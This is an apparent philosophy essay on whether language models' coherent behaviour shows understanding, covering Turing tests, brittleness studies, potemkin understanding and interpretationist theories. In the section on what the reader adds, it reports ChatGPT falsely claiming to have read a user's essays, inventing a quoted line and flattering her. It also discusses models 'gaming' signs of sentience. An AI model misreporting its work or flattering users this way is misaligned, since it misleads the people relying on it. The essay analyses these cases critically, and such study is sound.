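In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a young woman with this diagnosis while asking her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her home. These tasks produce clearly different patterns of brain activity in healthy people, and her patterns matched theirs. The researchers concluded that she was aware of herself and her surroundings. Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist, wondered why a conscious patient with undamaged motor pathways made no deliberate movements. In a later study, five of 54 patients could change their brain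 activity at will, and one of them used mental imagery to answer simple questions, according to the review *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, with 353 brain-injured adults at six centres. Staff used a standard scale to test whether each patient responded to commands at the bedside. Within a week of this test, they also recorded the patient's brain activity with functional MRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG), or both, while giving instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" or "imagine opening and closing your hand".

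| What the patient did at the bedside | Patients | Followed instructions on a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| No observable response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Observable response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The brain tests required patients to sustain a response over minutes, whereas the word "tennis" alone might cause brief brain activity in someone who understands nothing. Bodien and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as strong evidence that the patient is carrying out the task. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the patient cannot do it, since the tests missed 62% of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside. The 25% figure is also rough, because the share ranged from 2% to 45% across the centres and the two kinds of brain test often disagreed.

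These studies seem to refute premise 1 as it stands, because the doctors attributed understanding to people whose behaviour showed no sign of it. A defender of the premise can reply that researchers learned to interpret the scans by studying people who could respond. Each of the six centres had first tried its methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, of whom 70% to 100% produced the expected activity. Bedside behaviour also remains the reference standard for detecting whether a patient follows commands. The article *Can she hear me?* says physical movement has traditionally been "our only reliable proxy measure" of these abilities.

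A smaller study, *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, used bedside behaviour as the standard for calculating the accuracy of its tennis test. Nine of ten healthy people passed the test, but none of the three patients who followed commands at the bedside did. Two of the seven patients who didn't follow commands passed, and they were counted as false positives even though the main reason for having the test is to find patients like them.

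The reply shows that behaviour was the first test, but not that it is the only one. People originally checked thermometers against how hot things felt, and they can now use a thermometer to correct their sense of heat. In the same way, researchers who have calibrated a brain test on responsive people can trust its result over the impression that a patient's stillness gives. A defender could stretch "behaviour" to include brain activity that a patient produces on request. Premise 1 might then hold, but it would no longer be about coherent use of words, which is what models share with us.

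A similar test for language models would also be hard to calibrate. The brain researchers could start with healthy volunteers, who everyone agrees understand the instruction to imagine playing tennis. There are no language models that everyone agrees understand instructions, and a pattern of activity in a human brain has no obvious counterpart in a model's layers.

### What five minutes of chat can show

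A machine has now passed the Turing test, which may make premise 2 look like the easiest to establish. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

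Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They added ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a baseline. Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a particular kind of person. The others were told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

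| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In the combined results, even GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona reached that level. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against, in both groups of participants.

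This is good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat, but only weak evidence of understanding. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, although it can converse on subjects for which ELIZA has no rules, so the test isn't measuring how much either system understands. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The effect of the persona supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.5's rate doubled when its instructions told it to be an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much. The instructions didn't change its weights, and it is hard to believe that they doubled its understanding. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person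 each time. That is fair, and following such instructions throughout a conversation takes some skill. But Jones and Bergen too conclude that the test measures "humanlikeness" and doesn't directly test intelligence.

The interrogators' approach limited the test too. Turing's sonnet examination also takes just eight messages, so even a brief exchange can be searching. But these interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Saying something strange, or trying a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, worked better but was rare. Lack of knowledge was among the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model that displayed everything it knew might well have failed to pass as human.

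French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test without having experienced the world as people do. In such a test, the interrogator would ask "subcognitive" questions, which probe associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. One such question might be whether a dry biscuit or a ripe pear would be more annoying to eat while running. French thinks these questions can even reveal physical differences between the candidates.

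Language models have made French's claim less secure, because they train on a great deal of human writing, which contains traces of people's associations. Even if French is right, failing these questions would show that the candidate hasn't had a human life. A being with no mouth, for example, might do badly on questions about biscuits and still understand why a marble stays on a table.

The argument therefore needs premise 2 to say that a model can answer searching questions on a subject about as well as someone who understands it. This requirement is narrower than passing the Turing test, because the model needn't seem human, but it is stricter about the quality of the answers. Some models now meet it on many subjects. They also make mistakes that someone who understands the subject would hardly ever make, so the premise has to be defended subject by subject.

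### Signs that were already in the text

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, imagines taking a current model back to 1960 and letting people talk to it. Masley is convinced that serious people would say someone had built a machine that can think and understand the words it uses. That seems quite likely, but they would not know that the model had learned from an enormous record of how people talk when they think and understand.

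The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have developed this worry about sentience, the capacity to feel. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model, was sentient, partly because it said that being turned off would be "exactly like death". If a person said this, it would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA was trained to produce text like its training data, which included many descriptions of fear that readers had found believable, so it might well write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

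Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. In their sense, a system games a sign of sentience when it uses human-generated data to reproduce behaviour that tends to persuade people, without having the feelings that the behaviour normally indicates. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that is asked for soldering-iron advertisements and interrupts to complain that it feels anxious and miserable. They point out that even this would prove little, because their article, with this example in it, would soon be in the training text.

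Animals don't raise this problem, because they haven't learned which behaviour people find convincing. If an octopus nurses a wound and shows many other signs of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch was asked why the difference between being sentient and seeming sentient matters, and he called it "a huge problem".

The gaming problem bears directly on premise 3. The same behaviour can be better or worse evidence depending on how it came about, and we already take account of this with people. If two students hand in identical, perfect papers and one of them had the answers beforehand, we don't draw the same conclusion about both. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor reasonably begins to suspect that the student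 has cheated or memorised the answers. Treating models like people therefore includes considering how they came to give their answers.

It doesn't follow that everything a model learned from human text is worthless as evidence. People learn their words from other people too, including words like "I understand". What matters is how likely the sign would be if the system did not understand. We can measure the strength of a sign with a ratio:

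strength = P(sign, if the system understands) ÷ P(sign, if it does not).

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is no evidence either way.

Suppose that people say "Ah, I see" after 90% of the explanations they understand and 30% of those they don't. (These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.) The remark is three times as likely if they have understood, so it is modest evidence of understanding. Now suppose a model has learned from its training text that "Ah, I see" follows an explanation, and writes it 90% of the time whether or not it has understood. The remark is then equally likely in both cases, so it is not evidence of understanding.

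Correct answers to new questions can help distinguish understanding from guessing. Suppose a tester invents 20 variants of the marble puzzle, each with two possible answers. A system that understands the situation and gets each one right 95% of the time will get all 20 right about 36% of the time. A system that guesses will do so about once in a million attempts. A perfect score is therefore around 375,000 times more likely from the system that understands.

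That figure is too high, because the serious alternative to understanding is a shortcut, such as a cue in the wording that happens to give the right answer to all 20 variants. If a model without understanding has a one in ten chance of having such a shortcut, the ratio falls below 4. The tester can raise it again by varying the puzzles so much that no single cue is likely to work for all of them.

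The gaming problem is most serious for signs that a system can copy without having what they normally indicate, such as a confident tone, a textbook explanation or a graceful apology after a mistake. Post-training can make it worse by rewarding replies that raters like, since a rater who can't check an answer may reward one that merely sounds knowledgeable. The problem is much less serious where a reply has to be correct and the training text doesn't supply the answer. A model can't make a new program run by reproducing the way competent programmers talk. If a model apologises for a mistake and then answers further questions correctly, only the answers are evidence of understanding.

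This makes understanding easier to test than sentience. We can check an answer about the marble against where the marble is, but we have no comparable way to check a report of fear.

### What we ascribe and how we know

The philosopher John Searle rejected the other-minds argument in 1980 on different grounds. His Chinese Room thought experiment describes a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding any Chinese. One reply, the other-minds argument, was that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if a computer passes the same tests, we should conclude that it understands Chinese too.

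Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argued that a mental state must be more than running a program and producing the right output, because a system could do both without having one.

If Searle is right that such a system is possible, the constitutive claim is false. But coherent behaviour could still be a good sign of understanding, and the other-minds argument relies only on this evidential claim.

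Searle accepted much of the evidential claim. He wrote that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's over a large range, it would be rational to ascribe mental states to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it and had no reason not to. Grzankowski and colleagues propose a similar rule, but they disagree with Searle about what counts as a reason not to ascribe mental states. For Searle, it is enough to learn that the robot's behaviour comes entirely from a formal program. Grzankowski and colleagues deny that the usual facts about how models work and how developers train them settle the matter.

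## How much coherence shows and how it is tested

Searle and Grzankowski et al. both accept that a machine's behaviour is evidence of understanding. If they are right, the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of coherence the behaviour shows. A reply is weakly coherent if its sentences are grammatical, but a much more demanding kind of coherence requires the system to keep answering correctly however a tester rewords the question.

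### Four grades of coherence

Fluency is the lowest grade of coherence. A fluent sentence is grammatical and reads naturally, but it need not make sense, as in the linguist Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Fluency still takes some skill. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a system has to match the verb to "keys" and ignore the nearer "cabinet". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models were trained only on text with each subject right beside its verb. The models still got the agreement right when many words separated the two.

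In connected discourse, the sentences also relate to one another, as an answer does to a question or a reason to a conclusion. Establishing consistency across rephrasings and inferences takes more than one reply. The system has to give the same answer when a tester rewords the question, and it has to accept what follows from that answer. At the highest grade, fit with facts and action, what the system says is true and people or programs that act on it succeed.

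Here is how far different replies to the marble puzzle get:

| Grade | Replies that get this far and no further |
|---|---|
| Fluent sentences | "The marble is round. Many kitchens have a microwave." |
| Connected discourse | "The marble is in the microwave, because it was under the cup." Asked whether it will get hot: "No, it's still on the table." |
| Consistency | However the tester asks, the marble is in the microwave, it will get hot and the table is bare. |
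| Fit with facts and action | The marble is on the table, and someone who follows the system's directions finds it there. |

A system can meet a higher grade without meeting the lower ones, because a lucky guess can be true even if the system contradicts it a moment later. The consistent but mistaken system in the table may even be the better candidate for understanding. It is wrong only about whether the cup carries the marble, and it reasons sensibly from that mistake to its conclusions about heat and empty tables.

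### What the reader adds

Bender and colleagues hold that coherence is in the eye of the beholder, which is a reason to discount all of this. If readers supply the coherence themselves, it can hardly be evidence about the model.

ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fits this objection very well. Joseph Weizenbaum built it as a caricature of a psychotherapist. It matched the user's words against simple patterns and turned them into a prompt, so that "I have lost my marble" might come back as "Why do you say you have lost your marble?" Users who answered with long reflections felt that they were talking to someone sympathetic. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) uses Douglas Hofstadter's term, the ELIZA effect, for this tendency to credit a program with much more than it does. In such a conversation, the user supplies the topic, the facts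 and any reason for the next question.

Stone and Stojnić's main example comes from June 2025, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to an essay, which it called "a stunning piece".

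Guinzburg grew suspicious because ChatGPT hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram, and she asked whether it was really reading the essays. It replied that it had read "every word", and praised a line she had never written, about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". It then apologised and said that it could usually open pages on Medium but not on Substack. That was misleading too, because it hadn't read the Medium essays either.

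These replies were well connected. Stone and Stojnić point out that the replies answered Guinzburg's questions, contrasted one website with another, gave causes for what had happened, and withdrew earlier statements when she disputed them. She didn't imagine these links, since another reader could find them in the screenshots. But she added the assumption that something had read her essays, and gave it up when she compared the quotations with her own text.

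The reader contributes less at the higher grades of coherence. Even a sympathetic reader can't put a missing line into an essay, and a simple program could check whether a system gives the same answer to ten rewordings of a question. Stone and Stojnić add that Bender and colleagues' argument, taken far enough, implies that listeners also supply the meaning of human speech. Bender and colleagues could answer that people, unlike models, have intentions behind their words, but this would not affect the checks on consistency and fact.

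The exchange is good evidence that connected discourse can be almost entirely false. It is weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT could understand an essay, because ChatGPT never had the text. It should have said that it couldn't open the link. Stone and Stojnić connect the flattery with post-training, in which raters often prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that disappoints.

### How much a right answer counts

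The ratio that measures the strength of a sign also determines how far we should change our minds:

odds after = odds before × P(answer, if the system understands) ÷ P(answer, if it does not).

The second probability depends on the rival explanation, so an answer favours understanding only so far as that explanation makes it unlikely. Some invented figures for the marble puzzle make this concrete:

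| What the system does | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes fluent sentences | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Writes a connected reply | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| Answers the well-known puzzle correctly | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Answers a new variant correctly | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |

The figures for a system without understanding are high in the first three rows because of the gaming problem. The training text is full of fluent sentences and connected paragraphs, and it probably contains this puzzle with its solution.

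Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 10 that the model understands. One correct answer to a new variant triples them to 3 to 10, a probability of about 23%. If the tester then rewords that variant four times, a shortcut that worked once will probably work every time, so the probability barely changes. The tester could instead ask five questions that depend on different facts, such as a card under the cup, honey inside it, a hole in the table, a magnet and a steel marble, and a cup that was upright all along. If success on each is independent, five correct answers multiply the starting odds by 3⁵, or 243. The odds become about 24 to 1 in favour, a probability of 96%. Real questions are never fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but varied questions still count for much more than repeated ones.

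By these figures, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a correct one. A system that understands gets a new variant wrong 10% of the time, and one that doesn't gets it wrong 70% of the time, so a wrong answer divides the odds that the system understands by seven. It takes nearly two correct answers to make up for that.

### When a small change breaks the answer

Critics of language models often rely on failures of this kind. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning as follows:

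1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

In a standard example, models that correctly answered the surgeon riddle with "the boy's mother" gave the same answer when the story was altered so that she had already died. A single riddle could be a fluke, so Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made thirty pairs of original and altered riddles for *The Riddle Riddle*. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

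Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times. A hundred adults answered six riddles each.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is hard to explain unless the remembered answer interfered with solving the altered riddle.

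The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Fascendini and colleagues dropped the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so hardly anyone in the human group had a remembered answer to resist. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning. They differed a good deal from one another: Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its replies. The results are strong evidence that these models often answered from memory under these conditions, but not that a language model has to.

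Some older evidence of brittleness looks weaker after a retest. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a retest with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the problems with added details, so the retest used 945 new ones written by Claude. The original drop reappeared. But on the 117 problems in which GPT-5.5 judged the added detail clearly irrelevant, the drop was between zero and two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

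The post may be too generous in concluding that the models had reasonably taken the extra details as relevant. One of the discarded details was that the goods had cost €12 each "last month", which a careful reader would ignore when working out today's bill. The screening may therefore have removed some real mistakes along with the ambiguous questions. It does show that irrelevant information in itself no longer causes these models to make mistakes.

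### What else a failure can mean

A wrong answer divides the odds that a system understands by seven only if a system that understands would rarely give that answer. Suppose some obstacle makes a system that understands fail 60% of the time, while a system that doesn't still fails 70% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.86, which barely changes them.

Tokenisation can be such an obstacle. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception. A colour-blind driver who can't tell a red light from a green one may still know what each means. In cognitive scientists' terms, the model may still have the competence despite its poor performance.

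People also make systematic errors in things they are able to do. When experimenters read out a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake", many people later remember hearing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Psychologists explain this by associations among the words, and nobody concludes that people have no memory. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel with models that state plausible falsehoods. They explain the altered surgeon riddle much as they do the question about Moses and the Ark, saying that a familiar cue triggers a learned answer too quickly.

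What a test shows also depends on how finely we define the ability being tested. In a classic test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in a 2023 version, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character expected chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann cite later work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared when the story included an explanation of what a transparent bag lets people see. Those errors seem to come from a gap in the model's knowledge about seeing. They show that the model lacked part of the ability to reason about beliefs only if that ability includes knowing what people can see through. Otherwise, the test measured something else.

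Defenders could abuse these replies by excusing every failure as a problem of performance. To prevent this, they should have to derive a testable prediction from each excuse. If tokenisation is to blame for the miscounted letters, the model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. Pi and colleagues' excuse passed a test of this kind. For the surgeon riddle, a tester could drop the riddle format and state plainly that a boy's mother has died and that his surviving parent is a surgeon, then ask who the surgeon is. A model that answers correctly knows enough about families but fails to notice when a familiar riddle has changed, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than not understanding the story.

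### Definitions without use

Arguments that language models are brittle start from cases where a model answers one version of a question correctly and fails on another. A model can also explain a concept correctly but fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this second kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

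"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" explains why short exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. More formally, let an interpretation f of a concept be a rule that marks each relevant example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if f* is the only interpretation a human might have that agrees with f* on every question in S. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation f is not f*. Exams written for people are therefore reliable tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

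Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins, cases where a model defines a concept correctly but fails to use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme.

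| Task, after a correct definition | Wrong answers overall | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% to 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for the first task, which is twice the actual error rate. They doubled it because guessing would be right half the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the results look worse. It halves the figures for all three tasks to get error rates of 20% to 28%. This overcorrects, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first figure.

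They also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. In a further test, models that had just answered a question correctly wrote new questions on the same topic, answered them and graded the answers. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. The grades contradicted the models' own answers about 31% of the time across all models, and 33% of the time for o3-mini. So a model can judge its own examples consistently and still be unreliable on related questions.

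The essay's better objection is that the study has no human comparison. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues did test a stricter keystone that required some correct classifications as well as a definition, but it was only modestly more reliable. Without human results, the claim that no person would show these patterns of error rests on a few examples. The study does show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept.

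All seven models are now old. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a similarly structured test of newer models. The models had to work out the rules of invented physical worlds, restate them in a form they could apply, and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. In both of its failures, Claude stated a rule correctly, then dropped or distorted it in the restatement. This is much the same gap between stating a rule and using it as in the earlier test, though five trials per model are too few to show how common it is. The passes matter too, because no training text describes how things move in a newly invented world.

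### When explanation and success come apart

When a system's actions succeed and it explains why coherently, we naturally suppose that the explanation is correct. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested this on two technical jobs with Claude Opus 4.5, and repeated the work with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round the model received measurements, gave a diagnosis of what was limiting performance, chose a change and received the result. One job was to make small programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translated them into processor instructions. The other was to improve the training of a small neural network that classifies images.

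| Job | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the image classifier | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which make the processor wait for data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so the speedup had another cause. With the image classifier, the model correctly worked out that a new training method had made learning unstable, but its remedy didn't help, and the classifier's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

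Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from what the model could observe. Processor measurements show only indirectly what is happening inside the chip, so the model relied on common advice about fast code, which often works whatever the reason. The training measurements showed directly what had gone wrong, but not how to fix it.

The figures are rough. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named moved as predicted, even by coincidence, and Chacón Sartori estimates the uncertainty from such problems at 10 to 15 percentage points. In a side experiment that varied how much of its own history the model saw, the average success rate for changes never rose above about 33%, so the 72% may depend a good deal on the set-up. The study also assumed coherence because the model had to fill in a form with a hypothesis and an action, but filling in both doesn't guarantee that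 they fit together.

Both mismatches also occur in people. A baker can make excellent bread with a mistaken theory of yeast, and a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that nobody can cure. So neither shows that the model understood nothing. But the baker's theory isn't evidence of why the bread rose, and a model's fluent explanation deserves the same caution, even when its advice works.

### Proofs that a computer can check

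Mathematics offers a test that avoids most of the weaknesses described so far, which concern familiar material, ambiguous questions or human graders. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. As OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof exists both in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only the year before.

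Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and what comes earlier. It doesn't fill gaps as a sympathetic reader might, so the objection that readers supply the coherence doesn't apply to the steps of such a proof. People still have to check whether the formal statement at the top is the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind, because Lean can't, but this is much less work than judging the proof.

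These results also challenge the interpolation reading, on which models succeed only on cases close to their training examples. The models could not have memorised a proof of the conjecture, because nobody had one. They probably recombined known techniques, as human mathematicians do. But the surface of a problem rarely shows which techniques will work together, and one false step ruins a proof. If the models relied on similarity to their training examples, it must have been similarity in how arguments work. An interpolation reading that includes this kind of similarity is compatible with the models grasping how the parts of the subject fit together.

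The models' success at proofs certainly involves some selection, but they are not simply trying enormous numbers of proofs until a checker finds one that works. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most of those attempts began from a single prompt. Blind search would do far worse, because a proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. When an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone could verify it very quickly but that brute force was unlikely to have found it.

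In terms of the earlier calculation, a model would be extremely unlikely to prove an open problem without some grasp of the mathematics. Such a proof is much weaker evidence of understanding in other subjects. A model that proves theorems in analysis may still look for a trick in a riddle that has none, so we shouldn't treat a test of one ability as conclusive about the other.

The proofs also do little to settle the question of meaning. A formal proof stays valid whatever its symbols stand for, so Lean can check it without any information about waves or needles. Finding a proof is much harder than checking it, but both depend on how the symbols relate to one another. A sceptic can therefore accept that a model has mastered those relations and still doubt that the word "marble" in its replies is about marbles, or that the model means anything by it.

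## Views on which the right behaviour is enough

A sceptic who accepts every test result but still doubts that the model understands assumes that understanding is something more than behaviour. Several philosophical views deny this. Most are about belief and desire, but they extend fairly easily to understanding. If a system believes that the marble stayed on the table because nothing held it up, and uses that belief to answer questions about cards and heat, it has at least some grasp of how the parts of the situation fit together.

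### Dispositions to act and speak

Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, a behaviourist would say that you understand the marble puzzle if you would answer questions about it correctly and reach for the table if asked for the marble.

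Belief is harder to define in this way, because what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but not if they like getting wet. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker dealt with this by defining belief and desire together. His definitions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply to AI systems, are roughly these:

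- You desire P if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about, supposing your beliefs were true.
- You believe P if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to get you what you desire, supposing P and your other beliefs were true.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that strict behaviourism has few supporters today, while views like Stalnaker's remain influential. Some philosophers add a requirement about experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes being disposed to have certain feelings, such as surprise when it turns out to be false, so a system with no feelings could be at most a borderline believer.

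Other views consider only inputs and outputs. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an artefact could have a conscious, intelligent mind if its inputs and outputs were organised like those of a human brain, whatever its internal structure. This condition is demanding, since a brain receives signals from eyes, ears and skin and controls a whole body. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* applies more directly to models, claiming that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". But we can also falsify claims about a model's internal workings. For example, an engineer could examine a model and refute the claim that it retrieves its answers from a stored list.

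### Dennett's and Davidson's conditions

Interpretationists start from how we make sense of one another. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives their condition roughly as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. The condition doesn't mention brains, consciousness or any particular inner mechanism.

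We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance, and held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To exclude things like thermometers, he required that ascribing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. We could describe a thermometer as believing that it is 20 degrees and wanting to tell us, but we gain nothing by doing so, because we already know that the liquid expands when it gets warmer.

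Dennett still thought beliefs were real patterns in behaviour, not a convenient fiction. In his view, a pattern is real if some description of it is more efficient than a complete list of the details. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain this using John Conway's Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. Some groups of squares form a "glider", a shape that travels across the grid. Someone who spots a glider can predict where it will be without working out every square.

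In Donald Davidson's version, an interpreter has to make sense of a speaker from scratch. If someone says "The marble is in the cup" while looking at a marble on a table, they may have a false belief about the marble, or they may use "cup" to mean table. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together, and starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. Davidson thought this assumption was needed because people can be wrong about some things only if they are right about most. He held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn".

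Davidson's interpreter has less evidence about a chatbot than about a person, because the interpreter can't watch what a chatbot looks at or reaches for. Models that act over many steps provide more evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting GPT-3.5 to a program that stored memories and plans. The agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them met every resident, invited each to a Valentine's Day party and asked what activities they would like. It is hard to explain why the agent had all these conversations unless it had the goal of holding a party. We can check this interpretation because the developers had written that goal into the agent's description in plain English.

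### Behaviour alone or all the facts

Davidson's interpreter is allowed to use only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with a project David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and want to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts.

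The difference matters if two models would give the same answers to every question anyone could ask, but one keeps track of the marble and the other reaches its answers in a quite different way. Davidson's interpreter must ascribe the same beliefs to both. Lewis's may ascribe different ones, because Lewis counts behaviour as only part of the evidence. So only Davidson's kind of interpretation makes behaviour enough.

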